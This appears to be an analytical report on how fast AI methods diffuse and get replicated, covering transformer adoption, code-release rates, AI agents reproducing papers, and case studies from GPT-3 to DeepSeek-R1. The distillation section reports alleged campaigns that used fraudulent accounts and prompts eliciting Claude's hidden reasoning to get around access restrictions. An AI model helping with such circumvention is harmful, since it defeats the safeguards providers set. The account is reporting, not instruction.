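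Trišović's results also provide little evidence about closed models, because 53 of the 55 models in the breakdown by type were open. Citation counts also leave out some use, because people stop citing a tool once it has become a routine part of their software. Trišović notes that this makes older models look shorter-lived than they are, so lifespans may have shortened more than measured.

### How transformers displaced recurrent networks

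One can measure how quickly a method replaces its predecessor by looking at what new papers use instead of at citations. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues selected 23,567 papers on modelling sequences, such as sentences, from 39,116 language papers dated 2013 to 2022. They used a small language model to identify, from each title and abstract, which kind of network the paper used and whether its method relied on recurrence. They did the same for 35,265 computer vision papers from 2010 to 2019, when deep convolutional networks were replacing hand-made features, which were rules programmers wrote to pick out edges, corners and textures in a picture.

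| | Language | Computer vision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | Recurrent networks | Hand-made features |
| Share of papers | 43% (2016) to 7% (2022) | 45% (2010) to 1% (2019) |
| Newer method | Transformers | Deep convolutional networks |
| Share of papers | 0% to 47% (2022) | 0% to about 79% (2019) |

Recurrent networks went from their peak to the margins of language research in about six years. The shares are approximate. Two people checked about 100 of the language abstracts by hand, and the language models' majority label for whether a paper relied on recurrence matched the final human label in 74% of cases, rising to 88% when the paper clearly dealt with sequence modelling. Nearly half of the language papers in 2022 were classified as neither recurrent nor transformer papers, so the 47% transformer share doesn't mean that most researchers were still using methods older than the transformer.

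This displacement was much slower than in machine translation, where transformers had taken over the field's annual contest within 16 months. Contest teams have a stronger reason than ordinary researchers to adopt whatever scores best. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) followed the careers of more than 5,000 researchers who had published at leading machine learning venues in the decade before AlexNet. The venues turned to deep learning quickly, but researchers who had been successful before, or who belonged to established teams, adapted more slowly. Researchers who stuck to familiar topics tended to publish more papers, but after 2012 they also tended to receive fewer citations. A field-wide average therefore includes many people with good personal reasons to wait. A company racing to match a rival's model probably behaves more like a contest team, so the six-year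 figure is a poor guide to how fast competitors will move.

The newer method can later be displaced too. In the much broader collection of papers that Méndez Isla and colleagues examined, the use of convolutional networks leveled off around 2021 and then declined, which they attribute to transformers.

### Why the citation index reported nothing

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues were mainly interested in whether the text of papers could reveal such a change earlier than citations can. They compared their method with the disruption index, a popular measure of whether a paper has replaced the work it built on. The index is

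$$CD = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_j$ the number that cite both, and $n_k$ the number that cite only its references. A paper that made its predecessors irrelevant would score close to 1, and a paper that everyone cites together with its predecessors would score close to −1.

The usual version of the index requires a five-year wait, so it could not score the transformer paper until recurrent networks had almost disappeared from new papers on language. A shorter window would give an earlier but noisier score, because fewer citing papers would have appeared by then.

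Waiting did not help much. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues tried three versions of the index, and all three stayed near zero throughout the change. The 2014 paper that introduced attention to translation scored 0.10, and BERT scored −0.06. The transformer paper had no usable score because the database had split its record. One reason for the low scores is $n_k$, the number of later papers that cite only the new paper's references. If 1,000 later papers cite only the new paper, 500 cite both it and its references, and 50,000 cite only the references, the index is (1,000 − 500) / 51,500, or about 0.01. A paper that builds on very famous work will therefore score near zero even if it changes the field. Removing $n_k$ did not fix the index, because people who cite a breakthrough often cite the work before it too.

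### Whether the abstracts gave a forecast

The text-based method raised its alarm in the first quarter of 2016, 25 quarters before the disruption index could have scored the transformer paper. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues acknowledge that most of this lead comes from how the index is defined, since 20 of the 25 quarters are the five years it has to wait before scoring a paper. They call the detection "anticipatory" because the alarm also came five quarters before the transformer paper appeared.

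That is hard to accept, since the alarm went off because recurrent networks were more popular than they had ever been. The alarm was based on the quarterly share of papers whose methods assumed recurrence. It went off when that share stayed more than two standard deviations above its earlier average for two quarters in a row. In early 2016 the share reached about 62%, compared with an earlier average of about 20%.

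Someone applying the rule in 2016 would have learned that recurrence had become the dominant approach, but not that it was about to lose that position or what would replace it. The peak is recognisable only because the share fell afterwards. The same rule would presumably have flagged transformers as they rose from nothing to 47% of papers, and they are still the basis of nearly all language models.

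A better candidate for a forecast is the share of papers that openly challenged recurrence or complained about its limits, since dissatisfaction with a method might well grow before the method is replaced. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues measured both, and in language research neither rose enough to set off the alarm. In computer vision, papers challenging hand-made features did set it off in the first quarter of 2013, one quarter after AlexNet. Such quick detection would be useful to anyone trying to follow the field in real time, but it gave no advance notice because the change was already under way.

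Ustyuzhanin and colleagues acknowledge that they also chose both cases because the outcome was known. They did run the language method on papers where the choice of network didn't matter, and it correctly gave no signal. A proper test of forecasting would need the opposite kind of control, using methods that became dominant and stayed dominant for a long time. If the language method gives a signal for those as well, it can detect that a method has become popular but can't predict when the next one will arrive.

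## Code and model releases: how fast methods become usable

Code releases are better evidence than citations of when people could first run a method, because the sites that host code keep a dated history of every change. Citations can show only when people noticed the method.

A method becomes usable in stages. Its authors may release *official code*, the programs they used in their own experiments. Outsiders may write an *independent re-implementation* from the paper alone. The maintainers of a *standard library*, a shared collection of tested components, may add the method so that people can use it without understanding its details. The authors may also release the trained model's *weights*, or parameters, so that others don't have to train it themselves.

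A method can reach standard software libraries years after its paper is published. Google released code for the transformer in June 2017, the same month as the paper, and Harvard researchers published their own annotated version in April 2018. The maintainers of PyTorch, a leading deep learning library, added a ready-made transformer in August 2019. Specialists willing to work with Google's code could use the method within days of the paper, while people who waited for PyTorch had to wait more than two years.

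Outside machine learning, released weights matter most in making methods usable. Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, used a language model to sort 1,833 natural science papers that reused a trained model. The scientists had adapted an existing model to a new task in 1,329 papers, but had rebuilt a model from its published description in only 50. Some of the search terms favoured papers that used downloaded models, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap.

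### How many papers come with code

The share of papers with code at ten top AI conferences rose from about 5% in 2010 to about 35% in 2019, according to *Automatic Analysis of Available Source Code of Top Artificial Intelligence Conference Papers* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which examined 36,679 papers. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and colleagues, 2023) found that the share at least doubled between 2016 and 2021 at major conferences in machine learning, robotics and control engineering. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, it rose from 27.6% in 2016 to more than 60% from 2019 onward, while the robotics conference reached only about 5%. The largest count, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), used language models to assess 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. Among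 papers that reported experiments, the share with code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024.

*Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) put the average for three of those five conferences in 2024 at only 19.5%. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that this figure is lower because it counts only papers with a GitHub link in the abstract, and many authors put the link in the body or a supplement. *RECLAIM* used a language model to read the full text and supplements of 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and check that the links worked. Of the 687 papers the model could fully verify, 77% came with both code and data.

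| Count | Papers | What counted as code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Ten conferences, 2019 | A link that the text presents as the authors' own code | about 35% |
| Zhou and colleagues | NeurIPS, 2019 | Any GitHub link in the text, or an entry on the site Papers with Code | 69.7% |
| Seo and colleagues | Three conferences, 2024 | A GitHub link in the abstract | 19.5% |
| Coakley and colleagues | Five conferences, 2024 | A language model's reading of the paper | 69% |
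| Salunkhe and colleagues | NeurIPS, 2025 | Working links in the text or supplement | 77% |

Even counts based on full texts can disagree. For NeurIPS in 2019, Lin and colleagues found that somewhat more than 40% of papers had code, while Zhou and colleagues report 69.7%. Zhou and colleagues accepted any GitHub link, even to someone else's code, so they probably counted some papers wrongly. But the organisers of the conference's reproducibility programme reported 74.4% for the same year, so Lin and colleagues' stricter count probably missed many papers. Trends are therefore reliable only within a single study.

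NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. Zhou and colleagues credit it with that year's jump in code sharing, from 49.1% to 69.7%. Coakley and colleagues found that sharing at NeurIPS grew by about five percentage points a year before the checklist and at nearly the same rate afterwards, so they see a broader move towards openness. Both could be right, since a single jump in 2019 would barely affect the growth rates before and after it.

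Published code does not always run. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, tested the code for 31 benchmarks of language model safety, allowing up to four hours of setup and debugging for each. Only 39% ran without changes. Sharing code still seems to help a great deal with reproducing results. An earlier study that Coakley and colleagues cite reproduced six of seven papers that shared code and data, but only five of 15 that shared data alone. With so few papers, the 95% confidence intervals are very wide, roughly 49% to 97% with code and 15% to 58% without it.

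### Whether code speeds up uptake

In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, machine learning researcher Edward Raff describes trying to reproduce the results of 255 papers without using the authors' code. He succeeded with 162. In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) found that the papers he could reproduce had higher yearly citation rates after publication, as did papers with code. He had chosen many of the papers out of personal interest, so they may not represent the field.

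Chu and colleagues found a similar pattern among safety benchmarks. Benchmarks with code that ran as released had significantly more citations for their age, while those with code that needed changes did not. Neither a standard style score nor a measure of how easy the code was to maintain was associated with more citations.

These findings don't prove that releasing code makes a method spread faster. Well-known groups have more people to prepare code and would attract citations anyway. Chu and colleagues found that benchmarks by prominent authors received more citations, but they found no significant link between prominence and code quality. Authors may also take more care with code that they expect others to want. Popularity can itself improve code, because users report faults and the authors fix them before researchers test whether it runs. Both studies also relied on citation rates, which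 are a poor guide to actual use.

The reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019 would allow a better test of whether releasing code speeds up uptake. If it does, the time papers took to gain independent users should have fallen more from 2018 to 2019 at NeurIPS than at ICML, a similar conference that had no checklist until 2023.

### The end of Papers with Code

Such a test needs a record of which code belongs to which paper. For years the main one was Papers with Code, a free website owned by Meta that linked papers to official and unofficial code and kept leaderboards of benchmark results. Chu and colleagues knew of no other systematic tool for matching papers to code, and found only three errors in the 198 links they checked. But Lin and colleagues found that the site listed only about half of the papers they had identified as having code.

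Meta shut down Papers with Code without notice on 24–25 July 2025, according to *Papers with Code* (2026), a page on CodeSOTA, which hopes to replace the site. Within days the old address led to Trending Papers, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that lists popular papers with their code. CodeSOTA counts 9,327 leaderboards and 79,817 links between papers and code on the old site. The number of links was probably higher, since *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) describes a January 2024 download of about 219,000 entries, some of them duplicates.

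Much of the old data survives. Coursera's *Papers with Code* describes a copy on Hugging Face that preserves the links and evaluation tables, but neither that copy nor the other surviving archive includes anything published since July 2025. The main loss is that the record stopped just as AI agents were starting to change how quickly people could re-implement a paper.

Niels Rogge, who works on open-source software at Hugging Face, has been building a successor. AI agents read the papers and compile the leaderboards, and Rogge checks the results. As of June 2026, it covered only high-impact papers, so it left out the failures.

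### Turning papers into code automatically

Seo and colleagues built PaperCoder, a system in which language model agents turn a paper into a complete code repository. The agents first plan the repository by listing what the paper requires, designing the files, deciding what order to write them in and collecting the experimental settings in one place. They then write a detailed specification for each file. Finally, they write the files in order, consulting the earlier ones so that the parts fit together.

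Another language model scored PaperCoder's code from 1 to 5. The code averaged about 3.7 when the model could compare it with the authors' code. When the model had only the paper for reference, PaperCoder's code scored about 4.7 and the authors' code 4.8. In a check of five papers, people had to change 0.81% of the lines to make PaperCoder's code run.

A judge that only reads code can't check whether the method works, so these scores are generous. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, set a harder test. Agents had to rebuild 20 ICML 2024 papers from scratch and run the experiments, and a marking scheme written with the original authors divided the work into 8,316 items. PaperCoder scored between 45% and 51%, depending on the underlying model, on a version that marks only the code. It scored 28% on ten of the papers when running the experiments and matching the results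 also counted. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that in early 2025 the best agent in the original test scored 27% and human experts scored 41%.

Newer models earn considerably more partial credit, but full reproductions are still uncommon. In *PaperBenchX* (2026), which covers 93 tasks from several sciences, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on average and took about six hours per task. It passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks.

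Salunkhe and colleagues measured how much a paper's releases help an agent reproduce its results. They chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and selected one result from each as the agent's target.

| What the authors released | Share of NeurIPS 2025 papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data | 44% | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 13% | 15% |

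These rates average about 30% when weighted by how common each case is. The four agents had one attempt at each paper, and Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the strongest models would probably do better. A run cost about $12 on average, or $66 for each confirmed success.

The agents' failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing allowance, so computing power was not the main obstacle. The most common mistake was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents did worst on the experiments that needed the most computing, where they reproduced one result in 48 attempts and used about 6% of the computing time available.

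Agents do much better when they can check their work as they go. In MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding whole programs, they can run the original program but not see its code. Agents rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly in at least one attempt, as Import AI (2026) reports, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each rebuilt a 16,000-line program for $100 to $400. Writing a lot of code is therefore no longer the main difficulty. An agent reproducing a paper has only a few numbers to aim for, and may have to train a model before it can compare its own result with any of them.

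Papers also omit details needed to reproduce their methods. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes details that authors assume readers know from earlier work, know-how that comes from running the code, and habits shared across a research community. The paper's system, PaperRepro, recovers some of this by analyzing the code of related papers and by repeatedly running and correcting its own. On 40 recent papers, its results differed from those of the official code by about 10% on average. It depends on related papers having public code, so it should help least when a method has few such papers.

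In the largest trial so far, Hugging Face invited people to use coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML 2026 over 19 days in July and August of that year. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of them and every claim in 266, or 12%. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

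When a published method needs little computation, AI agents can cut the time from paper to working code to hours or days, though not reliably. Even a partial reproduction can be enough to show a competitor whether an idea is worth pursuing, and at $12 a run the competitor can afford many attempts. Agents shorten the lag less for methods that need a lot of computation, and they have no paper to work from if the inventors never publish one.

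Withholding code also delays others less than it used to. Seo and colleagues note that some authors keep code private for security reasons, for example when a paper describes how to get around a model's safeguards, and that a system like theirs could recreate that code.

### The missing measurement

No study has tracked over many years how long it takes for a paper to get its first independent working implementation. Code-sharing figures give the share of papers with code but not when the code was released, and Raff's results cover only one person's attempts to reproduce papers. Code records therefore can't show how much the lag has shrunk, or whether it was already shrinking before AI agents arrived.

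Most of the material for such a study exists. One could draw a random sample of papers from the same conferences each year, including uncited ones, and measure time from the date each paper first appeared online. *Open Sourcing GPTs* has already matched more than 142,000 Papers with Code entries to such dates.

Finding the copies is harder. Wattanakriengkrai, Chinthanet and colleagues (2020), in *GitHub Repositories with Links to Academic Papers*, searched the README files of 4.8 million code repositories and found 20,278 that appeared to refer to papers. More than half of the papers did not link back to any repository, so a search that starts from papers would miss many copies. Researchers would then have to exclude code by the original authors and run the rest to find the earliest version that reproduces a chosen result. AI agents could now do much of this work, with people checking the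 results.

To avoid truncation, papers without a copy must stay in the calculation. The standard tool for this is the Kaplan–Meier estimate,

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $S(t)$ is the estimated share of papers still without a working copy at age $t$, $d_i$ is the number that gain their first copy at age $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that had none just before that age and are old enough to count. Suppose that 20 of 100 papers gain a copy in their first year. Of the other 80, 40 are only a year old, and 10 of the 40 older ones gain a copy in their second year. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so about 40% of papers gain a copy within two years, while a simple count would give 30%. Researchers could then compare this two-year share across publication years.

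Some copies would still be missing. Lin and colleagues found that 8.1% of the code links they collected no longer worked, and companies rarely publish the code they write to test a rival's idea. Someone else had therefore got the method working by the date of the first public copy, but may have done so earlier.

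## Case studies of replication: from GPT-3 to reasoning models

Researchers can date a replication from code records, but to explain why it took as long as it did, they have to study individual cases closely and talk to the people involved.

### GPT-3 and its followers

Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours in 2022 tracing how models like GPT-3 spread. His report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, covers GPT-3 and eight other language models and draws on conversations with about 17 people who had worked on such systems. Cottier classed seven of the nine models as "GPT-3-like", meaning broadly that their developers trained them to predict text using at least 10²³ operations.

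OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a better model called Gopher by December 2020, seven months later. The first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3.

The lags for Gopher and OPT-175B both depend on generous definitions. DeepMind kept Gopher private for another year, so outsiders could not have measured the seven-month lag at the time. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, has said that DeepMind was already scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, so seven months is not simply the time it took to respond to GPT-3. Cottier counted a copy as equal to the original if its scores were within 2%, and OPT-175B was about 2% worse on average across 14 benchmarks. With a limit of 1%, GPT-3 would still have had no successful copy. Meta also gave the parameters only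 to researchers it approved. Cottier was 90% confident that even in November 2022, almost 30 months after GPT-3, nobody could freely download a model that was clearly better.

The copy cost much less than the original. These are Cottier's estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
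| All computation, including experiments | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used. Better public software and published know-how also helped.

Computation was still the biggest obstacle. Cottier estimated that, in a typical project of this kind, computation cost in total 16 times as much as labour and 31 times as much as collecting the raw training text. Expertise was the second obstacle, though money could partly replace it. Only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with about $2 million for computation, because only they had the skill and hardware to waste almost none of it. Four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have managed it with about $10 million.

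Problems with data and ideas delayed replication less, partly because OpenAI had published GPT-3's design and training settings. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, saved about a month by reusing those settings. It then lost around two months because nobody had released suitable training code, and another four weeks to problems with data. The lack of code delayed Meta by only about two weeks. EleutherAI's final model was much smaller than GPT-3 and did not perform as well.

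DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, so a lack of resources probably does not explain why Google took an estimated 18 months to produce PaLM, a better model than GPT-3. Cottier concluded that the two leading laboratories had not realised how useful such models would be or how predictably they improved with scale.

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 first among the factors that sped up the development of similar models. Sponsored computing came second. A cloud company gave EleutherAI free use of its chips, and French state agencies provided about €3 million of computing for BLOOM, a similar model that anyone could download. Open-source tools for training large models came third.

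### Four routes and a cascade

Cottier distinguished four ways in which a group can acquire a model or method:

- **Open publication:** the developers release it, or allow someone else to.
- **Replication:** another group trains a model of the same design from scratch and gets nearly the same performance.
- **Incremental research:** another group makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets something comparable or better.
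- **Multiple discovery:** two groups arrive at the same result independently.

Until May 2022, developers obtained GPT-3-like models mainly through incremental research. They had produced nine that way and had not made the parameters of any of them widely available. After Meta released OPT-175B, more people obtained such a model through open publication than had ever built one.

These routes reinforce one another in what Cottier called a *diffusion cascade*. A company may keep its best model closed while other groups publish datasets, smaller models, training software and accounts of how to split work across thousands of chips. Each release removes one obstacle to rebuilding the closed model. For example, OPT-175B, BLOOM and EleutherAI's model were all built with Nvidia's open Megatron-LM software. A developer that withholds only the finished parameters therefore delays other groups less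 than it might expect.

Independent discovery seems to have played little part, but it matters for judging what secrecy could have achieved. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and its earlier work on *scaling laws* (formulas that predict performance from model size, data and computation), another group would have discovered one or the other after about six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. This is an informed guess that nobody can check. If it is roughly right, secrecy would have delayed the richest competitors by months, while everyone else would have needed much longer anyway because of the cost.

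Cottier warned that many of the estimates span a factor of ten and that all the cases come from one narrow area. The study also left out leaks and espionage, and none of its four routes quite covers hiring a competitor's staff or training on a competitor's outputs, both of which became more important with reasoning models.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced the first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September. It disclosed that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes before an answer. It also showed that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

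OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, training problems or amount of computation behind o1. It also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a summary instead, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training on o1's reasoning. Competitors therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what kind of training it involved, but had to figure out the details themselves.

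The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months later, with open weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its central experiment was R1-Zero, which learned to reason with no human examples to imitate. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a general language model it had just built, and had it write 16 answers to each question. A program then checked each answer for correctness and format, which is possible for problems with a known result or code that can run against tests. The training algorithm, called GRPO, scored each answer against the others in its group:

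$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to judge how well an answer is going. GRPO does without it, which saves a lot of computation.

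R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To build R1, DeepSeek therefore first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning, then trained on about 800,000 selected examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

The two reinforcement learning runs took under 12 days in total. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours on these runs and on creating training examples, which would cost $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure leaves out staff, earlier experiments on a smaller model and, above all, the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

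R1 matched o1 only in some areas. It scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for o1, but 30% on a test of factual recall, against 47% for o1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, and they are for the version of 17 December 2024. R1 came out four months after OpenAI announced the insight, but only about a month after the version of o1 it matched.

DeepSeek also had a head start, because its researchers had introduced GRPO in 2024, before o1 appeared. R1 is not a replication under Cottier's strict definition, since nobody outside OpenAI knew o1's design. It is closer to a mixture of incremental research and multiple discovery, sped up by the news that the approach worked.

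Other companies may have been faster. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, reports a rumour that Anthropic had reasoning models working within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic did not release one until February 2025, so if the rumour is true, most of the delay between o1's announcement and Anthropic's release came after Anthropic had solved the technical problem.

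### Copies of R1

DeepSeek disclosed far more than OpenAI had, but it did not release R1's training data. Outsiders also lacked many of the training settings, some of which DeepSeek published only in a later version of its paper. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the attempts to fill these gaps before that version appeared.

The easier approach was to collect problems, have R1 solve them and train a smaller model on the solutions. DeepSeek had done this itself, so its small models provide a standard for comparison. All the models below started from versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

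| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own small model | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then 3,600 harder ones | 73.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |

Within about 100 days, outsiders had matched DeepSeek's small model but not R1 itself. The scores may be slightly too high. Zhang and colleagues found that only Light-R1 and LIMO described properly removing test questions from their training data, and that part of another mathematics benchmark had leaked into several of the public datasets.

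Repeating the reinforcement learning was harder, and for models with about 7 billion parameters it worked less well than training on a stronger model's answers. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) gives 43.3% on AIME as the best result at that time from an open copy of the R1-Zero recipe, using a model of this size. DeepSeek's model of the same size, which was trained on R1's written solutions, scored 55.5%.

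### Distillation and hiring

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also use it to gain a capability without ever having seen the method behind it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would partly get around the practice of hiding chains of thought. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, so a competitor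 can evidently start learning from a model almost as soon as it goes on sale.

A second dispute concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only about six weeks earlier. That was enough time to collect its answers and use them in the final stages of training, which took days for R1, but probably not enough for Fable 5 to have shaped all of K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the allegation and that some credited K3's technical innovations. In September, Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported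 that OpenAI had made a similar complaint about Moonshot.

Capabilities also spread from China to the United States. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

The effect of hiring is harder to trace, and no one has measured how many months it saves. Researchers who change jobs know which experiments failed, which papers rarely mention. Epoch AI points out that people move both ways between rich and poor laboratories, for instance from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, and that the richest can pay most for talent. Hiring therefore probably spreads methods quickly among leading companies but does little to help those with less money.

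### How much distillation explains

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these Chinese companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's staff had got around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China and uses the distillation claim to argue that those limits work better than they seem to. Its records are good evidence that the exchanges took place, but they cannot show how much the resulting models gained.

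There is some evidence that outputs from other companies' models did not play a large role in teaching R1 to reason. Scientific American reports that DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, could not be completely sure the denial was true, but he thought other groups' replications showed that the recipe could work without such examples. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train the base model included many answers from OpenAI's models. But the base model's knowledge cutoff was July 2024, two months before o1 was announced, so those answers would have come from earlier models. Anthropic's complaint is about Claude and came out a year after R1, so it is weak evidence of how R1 learned to reason.

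Epoch AI tried to estimate how much distillation can help a company with a tenth of its competitors' computing power. Training small models on R1's outputs appeared to reduce the computation needed severalfold on a science benchmark and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics one. Such large differences suggest that narrow tests exaggerate the benefit. Epoch AI guessed that the reduction across a broad range of tasks was severalfold but less than tenfold. Smaller distilled models also did worse, with AIME scores falling from 72.6% at 32 billion parameters to 28.9% at 1.5 billion.

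In this experiment, DeepSeek trained the small models in the ordinary way, on examples written by R1. Epoch AI is slightly mistaken in describing them as learning from R1's full probabilities for each possible next word, which customers of a closed model generally cannot get. The experiment is therefore better evidence about copying closed models than Epoch AI suggests, although R1's examples included complete reasoning, which closed models usually hide.

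The amount of alleged copying varied widely between companies. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, compared with about 4 billion in the data DeepSeek used to distil R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude were about as long as MiniMax's, it would have obtained only about 1.5 billion tokens from them. LIMO's 817 examples showed that a small dataset can still be valuable, but distillation is unlikely to explain the same share of every company's progress.

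Epoch AI also doubts that copying methods can close a tenfold gap in computation, even combined with distillation. A follower that learned a new method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model, and the leader would keep improving while it did. MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, use much more computation for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they still have a lot to work out themselves. To settle the question, someone would have to compare versions of the same model trained with and without a competitor's outputs. The accused companies could do this, but they have little reason to publish the result.

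### SemiAnalysis's three eras

SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the AI industry, gives a more dramatic account. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. They conclude that open models have taken half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. For each era, they picked four benchmarks, scaled the scores so that the best on each was 100, and averaged them. They timed how long open models took to match the era's first closed model on this average.

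| Era | Closed model | Open model that caught up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1 | R1-0528, an updated R1 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The first figure is measured from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023. The original R1 scored 12.1 points below o1 on this measure, so catching up in reasoning took eight months rather than the four that R1's mathematics scores suggest.

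Cloutier and colleagues call the halving "remarkably consistent", but GLM-5.2 took only 29% less time than the updated R1. DeepSeek's V3, which belongs to the first era, almost equalled GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out. That is faster than the figure for the reasoning era. The apparent halving therefore depends heavily on which closed model represents each era.

Cloutier and colleagues chose the benchmarks partly by "personal taste" and acknowledge that developers can train for public tests. They add that their staff still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their measure. Their account is useful as a set of dated cases but is weak evidence for a law of halving.

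### From 23 months to four

The drop from OPT-175B's 23 months to R1's four is weak evidence that replication has become faster in general, because an older case was also quick. DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in late 2020 with only an outline of its design. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months. Their system, RoseTTAFold, came ten months before Meta finished replicating GPT-3. It scored about 80 against AlphaFold 2's 90 on a measure of structural accuracy and used roughly half the computation.

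| Original | Follower | Lag | What the follower could learn from | Reported cost | How close it came |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Gopher | 7 months | Design and settings | – | Better |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B | 23 months | Design, settings and newer open tools | $1.7 million for the final run | About 2% worse |
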